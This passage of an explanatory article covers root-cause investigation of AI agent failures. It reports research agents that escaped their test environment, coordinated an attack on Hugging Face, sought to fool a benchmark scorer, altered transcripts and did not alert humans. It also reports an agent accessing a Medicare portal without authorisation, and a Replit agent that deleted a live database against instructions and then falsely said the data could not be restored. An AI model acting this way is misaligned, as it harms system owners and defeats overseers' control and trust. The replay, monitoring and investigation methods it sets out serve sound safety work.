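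OpenAI found causes in the model's training. In some training tasks, the expected tools were missing or broken, and agents that finished by going outside the permitted environment still received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model and found that this behaviour became more common as training went on. This is consistent with the rewards having caused the behaviour, but testing that would require training the model again without those tasks.

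It also found causes in the system. The tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alert about earlier activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents then found another way out. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

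The benchmark also contributed. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. If those figures count each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. As in the example of the five routes, an agent that keeps working on a task it can't solve has more chances to find an open route.

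After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is good evidence that the setup mattered, but these safeguards changed what the models attempted, so the result doesn't show that stricter permissions would have had the same effect. A reviewing model also flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested.

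OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The June alert is a reason for some caution about this claim, because staff received it and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They say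 OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI at first gave Wijk and colleagues only about 80 selected transcripts, and soon added about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

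The investigators tested the larger set with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and most of the others to a particular agent. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With the smaller set, they had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, but now they could follow an assignment from the agent that gave it to the agents that carried it out. Other investigators could use the same test whenever they have two records of the same events. Agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places, though every alteration the investigators found was small.

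Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people couldn't read them all. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. It searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and picked out passages for the investigators to check. It made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying but say they can't rule that out.

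The records still show that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask the company for data. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well the safeguards worked. An investigation with those limits can establish what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but not how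 much the model and its permissions each contributed to the attack, because that requires evidence about both training and safeguards.

METR had described a broader kind of investigation in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR considers necessary to find a root cause. The table compares that list with what the investigators had.

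| Access that METR asks for | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
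| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The first item would let investigators test causes rather than infer them. For example, they could give the research model a solvable task instead of an impossible one and count how often it still looked for a way out. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the original test exactly because, as Forlini notes, OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report the prompt's main point, that an agent must use only the specified flaw and would fail if it used another method. The agents didn't follow this clear instruction.

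### A disagreement about motive

The two reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. By then, the agents already had answers the scorer would have accepted, but they mistakenly believed it would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. If this account is right, a false belief about the harness helped cause the attack.

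The evidence for it comes mostly from the agents' written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could study other runs to learn about the scorer.

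The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove one reason to attack Hugging Face, but agents trying to understand the scorer would still have a reason to attack it. An accurate description of the scoring might remove that reason, though it could also make cheating easier.

Neither side used activations to support its account. The main methods Wijk and colleagues list are searching and classifying transcripts and messages, with no probes, sparse autoencoders or activation patching. OpenAI describes reviewing written reasoning, actions and outputs from tests and training. METR's list, as The Decoder reports it, doesn't include access to activations either.

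Activations might help here, because the reasons an agent wrote down may not be the ones behind its decision. OpenAI kept the research model's weights in restricted storage, so where it has an agent's complete context, it could rerun the model and recompute the activations. If researchers could find a representation of the scorer, they could suppress it and see whether the agent still chose to join. The result would apply to one decision by one of about 700 agents, so they would have to repeat the experiment on many agents to establish what usually drove their decisions.

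### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face investigators had both the agents' actions and their reasoning. Much less is available for a case that Infosecurity Magazine reported, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Those facts establish that the agent did something the portal's owner hadn't authorised and that nothing stopped it in time, but not how much of the fault lay in the model and how much in its permissions.

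"Unauthorised" can mean that the agent defeated a working check on the portal, or that the portal accepted a request its owner never meant to allow. In the second case, the portal's log could look normal, with a valid request and a successful response. The word also doesn't indicate whether the agent was following an instruction, misunderstood one or went beyond its task.

An investigator would need records from both organisations before blaming either the model or the portal. OpenAI would have the agent's instructions, context and tool calls, while Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's services, would have the requests that reached the portal and the rules that applied to them. Matching these records by time would show which of the agent's actions led to the access, if neither side had deleted its logs before the late notice arrived.

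### A deleted database

An agent can do serious damage without getting past any access restrictions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody should change anything, and had told the agent not to make changes without his approval. The agent deleted his live database anyway, using access it already had.

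The parts of the conversation that Lemkin published show that the instruction was in the agent's context and that the agent later acknowledged breaking it. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Its explanation for the deletion, that it had "panicked", deserves little more trust, since the model wrote it afterwards in reply to his questions. The conversation therefore doesn't explain why the model ran the command despite the instruction.

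Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored repeated instructions and that he had no way to enforce a freeze. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Both were right, because Lemkin's first complaint was about the agent attempting the deletion, while Masad's remedy was about whether the system allowed it.

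Replit could make that change without knowing why the model had run the command. If the agent has no credentials for the live database and no other route to it, the second factor is zero for that kind of deletion, however often the model tries. The separation does not change the first factor, so if a customer later gives the same agent access to live data because a task requires it, the model may be just as likely to ignore an instruction as before.

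## Finding a failure without access to the weights

Replit could separate its databases without examining the model's weights, and many agent builders have no access to the weights of the models they use. They send each context to a commercial model through an API, which returns the output while the computation stays on the provider's machines. They still control the harness, including the tools, memory and permissions, so they can do much of the search for a failure with nothing from the provider except more model calls.

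### What each kind of access allows

With an ordinary API, a builder can save every context, edit it and send it again. Chen and colleagues recorded their traces with a small program between the agents and the API, which copied each request and response without any change to the agents' code. If the API returns the probabilities of the output tokens, the builder can compute warning scores like the one Wu and colleagues based on the tools' full names. The API doesn't return activations, and it may return only a summary of the written reasoning.

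A hosted model may not return the same output twice for the same input. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that outputs from hosted models vary even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the highest-scoring token. Rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests for processing, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add that models behind an API change over time and that an outside user can't hold them fixed.

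A provider can go further with its internal tools, because it has the weights and can recompute the activations for a saved context. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude models this way. A customer who asked for such an examination would receive the provider's findings but could do little to check them.

With open weights, a builder can do all of this directly, including patching and steering. The model also stays the same for as long as the builder keeps the file. Shah observed that a local model repeated its output exactly when it had a fixed random seed and handled one request at a time.

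### Turning an internal finding into an outside test

A builder who can't read activations can still use findings from other models by working out what each one predicts about the text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known names suppress the features for "can't answer". If something similar makes the shop's agent guess delivery dates, the agent should guess more often when the context mentions a famous courier than an invented one. The builder could change the courier's name in 50 saved contexts and count the guesses. A difference would fit the hypothesis without proving it, because the model may also have learned the famous courier's usual delivery times. No difference would be a reason to look for another cause.

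Wu and colleagues' steering was weakest when tools were similar, so a builder whose agent confuses refund_item with refund_order might also rewrite the two descriptions to be less alike, then count the mistakes again.

For some hypotheses, the builder can experiment on an open model as a stand-in. The builder first checks whether the open model makes the same mistake in the saved contexts. If it does, activation patching may suggest which part of the context matters, and the builder can then change that part in the text given to the commercial model.

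A result from one model may not transfer to another, because the two have different weights and can produce the same mistake through different computations. A direction found in one model's activations has no meaning in another's. Even when Shi and colleagues derived a correction separately for each model, it helped Qwen but failed on Gemma. Aghzal and colleagues point out that most mechanistic explanations come from narrow, unchanging tasks, so a builder may be relying on a result from a simpler task as well as a different model.

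Sometimes a stand-in model doesn't reproduce the failure. Canale and Soulis ran small models as agents in a simulated shop. On 20 tasks about late deliveries, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 failures that recurred reliably when replayed. Qwen 3.8 Flash produced none in 210 attempts at 70 such tasks, including those 20, so a builder who chose it as a stand-in for DeepSeek would have had no failure to examine.

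The last option is to ask the provider. A useful request would include a saved context, the exact model version, the share of replays that fail, and a narrow question, such as whether the model represented a tool's result when it chose an order. The provider may refuse. Even the investigators OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the main model involved.

### A procedure for locating the failure

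The cheap checks should come first, since they may make hundreds of replays unnecessary.

1. Preserve the full record of the run, along with a copy of the database as it was, before anyone retries the task.
2. Check the tool results and permissions. If a row was out of date, or no rule covered the action, the builder may already have found something to fix.
3. Replay the run from successive steps to find where the outcome was settled.
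4. Change one component at a time, such as a memory note, a tool result or the model.
5. Repeat each version often enough to separate its effect from chance.
6. Decide whether anything remains that only the model's internals could explain, and whether the answer would change what the builder does.

For the third step, the harness has to hold the early part of the run fixed. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu et al., 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that stores every request to a model or tool along with the response. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents and intercepts their requests. If a request matches the stored one, it returns the stored response. Otherwise, the replay stops. From the chosen step onwards, the agents use the live model and tools again.

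Suppose an agent processes a refund in five steps. When the run is replayed from step 1, 2 or 3, the agent refunds the wrong order about 30% of the time. When it is replayed from step 4 or 5, the agent always does. Steps 1 and 2 look as important as step 3 only because replaying from either one also makes the model choose again at step 3. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice can still change the outcome, here step 3, and calls it the point of commitment.

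Having the model choose again from the same input can't expose a mistake in that input. A stale memory note, for example, will be in the context every time. The builder has to change the input itself. Shah lists four changes to try: force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier context, or switch to another model from that step on. A builder can also change a permission rule. Payments and emails must go to a simulated service during these tests, because each replay could otherwise issue a real refund.

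A fix needs repeated tests because an agent can recover by luck. If an unchanged run fails in 30% of replays, a useless fix will appear to work 70% of the time when tried once, and will pass five tries in a row 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The builder should therefore also replay the unchanged run from the same step, and over the same period in case the provider updates the model partway through.

### What replay studies have found

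Luan and colleagues measured how unstable agents' outcomes are. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using a DeepSeek model at temperature 0. When they restarted a task from the beginning, the same failure recurred 68.0% of the time. When they used SymTrace to replay the stored run up to the step that human annotators had marked as the failure, it recurred 80.8% of the time. The difference was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps, and 26 points when it could reuse at least nine.

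Successful runs were unstable too. When 54 of them were rerun three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A builder who changes a prompt and reruns a failed task once therefore learns very little from the result.

A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. In one case, the agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. In one full rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but stated in their output that they had relied on general historical patterns.

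Luan and colleagues found that full reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. A single intervention repaired 20.1% when made at a step where a monitor had detected a symptom, such as an ignored constraint, and 3.7% when made at a random step. The monitor-guided intervention also gave the agent advice tailored to the symptom, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding the right step.

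Canale and Soulis used a stricter test. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs and asked each model to choose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued from the new action five times, and from its own original action another five times. They scored each model by

repair effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The second term works like a placebo in a drug trial. Replaying the original action from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time, so without this term, lucky successes would have counted as repairs. The average repair effect ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran below its highest reasoning setting, to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. No differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

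In one of these runs, the agent failed because its email to a customer about late-delivery compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none of five. Five continuations are too few to be sure that this second repair helped, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time if the repair had no effect.

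Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the refund could each rescue the run. If both repairs work, their success gives no reason to call one step rather than the other the root cause. Canale and Soulis say their score measures effective intervention, and that a study of why agents fail would also need attribution labels.

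Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *DoVer* about attempts to name a single responsible step. Their system splits a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, proposes a cause for each part, then tests each one by editing a plan or instruction and letting the agents continue. It turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on tasks from AssistantBench, 28% on tasks from GAIA, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems with a different agent framework. The tests confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed causes, depending on task difficulty, and left the rest undecided.

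In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs by changing a step. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because 354 of the repairs come from three of the four benchmarks, where they predicted the outcome of the changed run instead of running it again. On the fourth, a set of programming problems, they ran the corrected code and repaired 41.2% of failures. A simpler method that had the model criticise and rewrite its answer repaired 80.3%, though with larger edits.

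Shah tested the point-of-commitment rule only on artificial systems with a known cause. The rule found the right step in a three-step example, which shows that the calculation works but not how well it would do on a real agent.

### A refund agent that chooses the wrong order

In this invented example, the agent's builder has only API access to the model. A customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, and the order-lookup tool correctly identifies the order as 4471. The agent's memory also contains a note from an earlier conversation, "Open complaint: order 4390", although the shop settled that complaint weeks ago. The agent refunds order 4390 instead of order 4471.

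The builder has already confirmed that the tool result was correct and that the permission rules allowed a refund on either order. The builder replays the run from successive steps and traces the failure to the point where the model chooses an order. In 100 replays from that point with a simulated payment service, the unchanged agent chooses and refunds the wrong order 30 times. Next, the builder changes one thing at a time and runs 100 replays of each version.

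If p₀ is the rate of wrong choices in the unchanged run and p₁ the rate after a change, an approximate 95% interval for the reduction is

(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 √[ p₀(1 − p₀)/100 + p₁(1 − p₁)/100 ]

For the corrected memory note, this gives

0.26 ± 1.96 √(0.0021 + 0.000384) = 0.26 ± 0.098

or a reduction of between 16 and 36 percentage points.

| Change | Wrong order chosen | Reduction in points | Approximate 95% interval |
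|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 100 | – | – |
| Stale memory note corrected | 4 of 100 | 26 | 16 to 36 |
| Different refund policy retrieved | 29 of 100 | 1 | −12 to 14 |
| Different model | 12 of 100 | 18 | 7 to 29 |
| Stricter permission | 30 of 100, none refunded | 0 | −13 to 13 |

The memory note clearly affects the choice. Correcting it removes a misleading order number and may also supply the right one. To separate these two effects, the builder could delete the note and run another 100 replays. The four remaining mistakes show that the agent can choose the wrong order even without the stale note.

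The policy test found no effect, but the interval includes both a reduction of 14 points and an increase of 12. The builder would need roughly 650 replays of each version to narrow it to about 5 points either way. Running that many would be worthwhile only if there were another reason to suspect the policy.

Switching models also helps, so the failure depends on the model as well as the note. The two reductions add up to 44 points, more than the 30 that could be removed, so the note and the model can't each account for a separate part of the failure. The test doesn't show how the two models differ internally. Before adopting the new model, the builder would also have to check that it does as well on other tasks.

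The stricter permission rule blocks a refund unless the order contains the item in the customer's complaint. It leaves the model's choice unchanged and stops all 30 wrong refunds. The approximate interval for the reduction in wrong refunds is 21 to 39 percentage points, but the formula treats the observed rate of zero under the rule as exact. If the true rate were 3%, 100 replays would still show no wrong refunds about 5% of the time. The builder should also check whether the rule blocked any of the 70 correct refunds, and what the agent tells the customer after a refusal.

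Because all of these replays start from one saved conversation, they show why this customer's refund went wrong but not how often stale notes cause wrong refunds across the shop. To estimate that, the builder would have to repeat the memory test on a sample of other conversations.

It is still unknown why the model followed the note instead of a correct tool result. The builder can narrow down the cause without the weights by moving the note to a different place in the context, adding its date or labelling it as unverified. If the label cut the mistakes from 30 to 10, the shop would have a second useful fix, but the builder still wouldn't know how the model weighs one source against the other. Patching the note's representation in an open model might suggest an answer, which the provider could then check in the commercial one. The shop doesn't need that answer for this refund, because it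 can correct the note and keep the stricter rule. The answer would matter more if the agent also followed old notes in cases where no simple rule could catch the mistake.

### ATLIS and the move to deeper analysis

A shop with thousands of conversations a day can't replay each one a hundred times, so it needs a way to choose which ones to replay. *Position* proposes ATLIS, the Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack, which combines light, continuous monitoring with deeper analysis after an incident. The table applies its five layers to the shop, with examples and access requirements.

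| Layer | Example in the refund case | Access it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time behavioural monitoring | Flag refunds on orders with no open complaint | The harness's records |
| Mechanistic circuit analysis | Find how the model weighed the note against the tool result | Weights and activations |
| Abstraction-level bridging | Connect that computation to the agent's plan and use of memory | Activations and the trace |
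| Multi-agent analysis | Check whether another agent wrote or passed on the stale note | Linked traces from both agents |
| Safety and alignment | Decide when to block a refund or call an employee | Permission rules and the trace |

*Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*, a chart from the Vector Institute (an AI research centre in Toronto), shows what each layer does at five stages of an agent's life. Before release, developers test the agent and set its limits. During deployment, they record its normal behaviour so that they can look for departures from it in everyday operation. The last two stages are incident response and learning from the incident.

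As a problem becomes more severe, the system escalates from logging the agent's action to issuing a warning, then blocking the action, then shutting the agent down. The analysis also requires more computation. In routine operation, the second layer samples only a few important activations, while researchers extract full circuits offline after an incident. Vector Institute rates the compute required as low for continuous monitoring and high for full circuit extraction.

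A builder with only API access can't carry out the second layer, or the part of the third that depends on it. They can still carry out the other three, and replaying runs with changed inputs can replace some of the second layer, as in the refund case. An agent that flagged refunds on settled complaints could queue those runs for replay, and the shop might ask the provider to examine the model's internals only if the same unexplained choice kept recurring.

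ATLIS appears to be untested. The conference slides for *Position* illustrate it with an agent whose referrals to palliative care begin to diverge. In this example, monitoring detects the change, the middle layers trace it to the weighting of memory and a handoff between components, and the system alerts a clinician. The slides don't report how many failures ATLIS catches, how many false alarms it raises or whether its deeper layers find the right cause. Finding the cause is the most doubtful step, because researchers have only partly explained the internal causes of failures in realistic agents.

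Canale and Soulis tested a simple form of live monitoring. A supervising model checked each irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, intervened in all 62 runs that were heading for failure and in 3 of the 25 that were heading for success. Its interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 43.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points as a live supervisor, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same failures afterwards. The test covered only one simulated shop, but anyone adopting something like ATLIS would have reason to choose the model that monitors refunds separately from the one that investigates failures.
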